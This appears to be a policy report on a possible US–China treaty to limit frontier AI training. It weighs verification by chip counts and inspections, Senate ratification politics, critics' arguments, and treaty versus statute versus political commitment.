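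Congress could also make a treaty easier to ratify by regulating AI companies first, so that ratification changed less for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes rules in three phases: risk assessments before large training runs, then better security, then usage reports and audits of data centres. Even the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up will need some domestic rules. The China specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

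Suppose a senator values Chinese restraint at 7, capping American companies at −8, and admitting inspectors at −2. A treaty that did all three would be worth −3, so the senator would vote no. If a law already capped the companies, the treaty would add only Chinese restraint and the inspectors. It would then be worth 5, and the senator would vote yes.

But a senator who expected the treaty to follow would see the law as the first part of a bad deal and vote against it. Passing the law first therefore helps mainly when legislators want the law for other reasons, for instance after a serious accident.

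A hawkish senator would object that the United States would be making its main concession before China had offered anything. Congress could meet this objection by delaying the law's effect until China adopted matching limits, but Beijing would then control the timing, much as the Duma's conditions on START II gave the US Senate control over when that treaty took effect.

### What inspectors would see

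Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. They explain why some technologies are easier to control than others by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armies and economies use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access to catch a violation. If the technology is widely used, that access also reveals more unrelated information.

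| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: agreements with many ways to verify | Warships, aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military uses hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why the second property matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal civilian nuclear secrets. But they did not mention any risk to the rest of their security, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

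Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" at the bottom right of the table and expect attempts to limit it to fail. They suggest regulating behaviour instead. A rule that humans must control nuclear launches, for example, restricts what a government does with AI without limiting which models it has. The drawback is that other governments can respond only after one has broken the rule.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic about a cap on training. Inspectors need to separate military from civilian uses only if the treaty treats them differently. A cap on all large training runs would be easier to check, since inspectors would measure computing power whatever its purpose. But it would also cover more sites and more of the economy, which would make the treaty harder to get through the Senate.

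Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, is more hopeful. He proposes building mechanisms into AI chips that record how their owners use them, so that inspectors could check a training run without reading the model or its data. Nuclear inspectors worked under a similar limit during New START, when they counted the warheads on a missile beneath soft covers that hid the design. Baker thinks AI verification could become about as difficult as nuclear verification if researchers first develop chip mechanisms that are secure, affordable and able to protect secrets.

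Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more doubtful in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They contrast AI with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No test of an AI system can show in advance, to every expert's satisfaction, that it will not cause harm. This is a good argument against a treaty that bans dangerous models, but it is weaker against one that counts chips and operations, because those counts are closer to physical measurements.

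#### How opponents use the remaining doubt

No monitoring system would catch every violation, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed the inspections.

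Daley thinks that with AI, each attempt to solve this problem could make it worse. A country that fears espionage limits what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better AI tools don't necessarily help, because a tool that detects a hidden training run could also be used to infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records.

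Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention made such a demand in 1996, when they proposed barring ratification until the director of central intelligence certified that American agencies could monitor the treaty with high confidence. A statement in the Congressional Record (1996) called this "an impossible standard" because anyone can make chemical weapons with simple equipment in a small space. A senator could propose the same condition for an AI treaty, and it would need only a simple majority to pass.

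The argument would be hard to settle with numbers. If monitors had a 30% chance each month of finding a secret data centre, they would have a 66% chance of finding it within three months and an 88% chance within six. Supporters could say that monitors would probably catch a cheat within six months. Opponents could answer that a three-month training run would go undetected about one time in three, and that finding a model after someone had copied it would be too late.

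Daley recommends that both countries test monitoring systems together before they negotiate, using agreed methods and publishing how much uncertainty remains. Opponents would then find it harder to invent new technical objections just before a vote. He also wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected. He calls this *filterability* and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined government.

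Joint testing takes time, which AI negotiators may not have. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring for the nuclear test ban before governments agreed on the treaty, and the Senate still rejected it in 1999.

### Starting with two states

By March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it had not entered into force, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models. Adding more members would not create such duties.

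An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development with two ratifications. Finke imagines one among China and the members of NATO, which would need 33. If the United States and China each had an independent 50% chance of ratifying, the chance that both would ratify is 25%. If the other 31 countries also had to ratify, each with an independent 95% chance, the chance of entry into force would fall to about 5%. The drafters could avoid repeating the test ban's 44-state rule by letting the agreement take effect between the United States and China and inviting others to join.

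Legislators can also refuse to ratify until a long list of other countries has done so. Another amendment to the chemical weapons resolution in 1996 would have delayed American ratification until countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had ratified. This would have let the governments the United States trusted least decide whether it joined. A similar condition for AI might require Russia to ratify first.

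An agreement that starts with two states does not bind other countries. Finke worries that one of them could get enough chips to match the members' largest permitted training run. He suggests letting members withdraw at four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that they could respond before the outsider caught up. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice. A shorter period might reassure senators who fear being trapped in a treaty, but it would also let China leave quickly.

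The two countries would also need other countries to help enforce their agreement. Daley notes that any working system would depend on countries that host chips and cloud services. Scher and colleagues propose that members use export controls and sanctions to pressure countries outside the agreement, and that they be allowed to go further to disrupt a dangerous project. Senators might like a treaty between two countries but still object to what it committed the United States to do about a third.

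### The case against limiting AI by treaty

Some critics think any such agreement would harm the United States, however well designed. Dodge and Hochberg make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute. They expect China to cheat, and they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's Cold War record. They say American courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also say China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

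One paper argues that the usual method of arms control, counting weapons and capping the number, does not suit AI. The same model can write a legal brief or plan a cyberattack, with no change that an inspector could see. The paper also argues that international programmes can spread the technology they are meant to control, as Atoms for Peace did in the 1950s when it trained people who later worked on nuclear weapons. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these arguments.

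Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China the inputs to AI, including chips, chipmaking machines and cloud access. They cite estimates that the United States and its allies could control these inputs for another five to ten years.

Their point about unequal enforcement is strong. An American company that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits and leaks to the press, while a Chinese military laboratory would face neither. Inspections reduce China's advantage but do not remove it. Baker found no known major failure to detect cheating under the strictest nuclear inspection systems, though he accepts that a violation could have stayed secret. He found one serious violation under the three most closely monitored US–Russian treaties, a banned Russian missile. The United States detected it, but Russia did not return to compliance and the treaty collapsed.

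A treaty can count chips and training operations, but these become a weaker guide to what a model can do every year, so the claim that nobody can count AI is only partly right. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, an export ban, also depends on tracking chips, and they describe how smugglers and cloud customers evade the current controls. If officials cannot trace chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they will have trouble enforcing a ban too. Even a poorly enforced ban slows China somewhat, though, while a treaty with the same gaps might restrain only the side that obeys it.

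The argument that a pause favours the country that is behind is about as strong for anyone who expects a small lead to become decisive. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Daley accepts that a leader who expected winning to bring a lasting advantage would have no reason to join even a system that only gave warning of large training runs. An agreement can benefit both sides if they expect the lead to keep changing hands or fear losing control of the technology. The evidence does not settle which view is right, and critics need only 34 senators to block a treaty.

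### Three possible packages

The president could submit an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, ask both houses of Congress to pass a law approving it, or make a political commitment without congressional approval.

| | Senate treaty | Statute-backed agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seven weeks to 49 years for arms treaties that passed | About four months for the SALT I Interim Agreement | Days or weeks once the leaders agree |
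| Votes needed | 67 senators if all vote, plus a law to bind companies | A House majority and usually 60 senators | None |
| Enforceability | Binds the country on ratification, and companies once Congress passes the law | One law can bind both | Depends on existing law |
| Durability | A president can usually withdraw | The same, unless Congress restricts withdrawal | A president can drop it at any time |

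Approving an agreement by statute is not always faster than approving it as a treaty. The ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement were signed on the same day in 1972. The Senate approved the treaty in early August, but the law approving the Interim Agreement was not complete until the end of September. The advantage of a statute is clearer when an agreement covers companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty, needed a separate law before officials could enforce it on private plants, and Congress took 69 months from the signing to pass that law.

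A political commitment would suit incident reports and exchanges of testing methods, which require little of either side and benefit from starting early. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries can support. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that it may be too early for limits and recommend starting with *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk by making each side's activities more visible. Scher and colleagues would begin the same way and work up to the full ban they propose. But leaders could point to such measures as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

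A statute would best suit Daley's proposal that companies declare large training runs in advance. Congress would have to pass a law to impose duties on companies anyway, and declarations would burden them less than a cap. The House could still refuse to pass the statute, and 41 senators could block a vote unless Congress had agreed to fast-track rules. If the agreement also limited the armed forces, many senators would insist on a treaty.

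Congress would have to pass a law to cap training whatever form the agreement took, so a treaty would need 67 Senate votes on top of the votes for that law. A treaty might still be worth the trouble if China doubted that a bare majority would keep its word. But a treaty that passed with 67 reluctant votes would probably be less secure than a law that both Democrats and Republicans supported.

Trump's remaining time in office limits all three. If Trump and Xi signed an agreement in January 2027, Trump would have two years to win approval before his term ended. That would be enough at New START's pace, but at the Chemical Weapons Convention's pace the vote would come under the next president.
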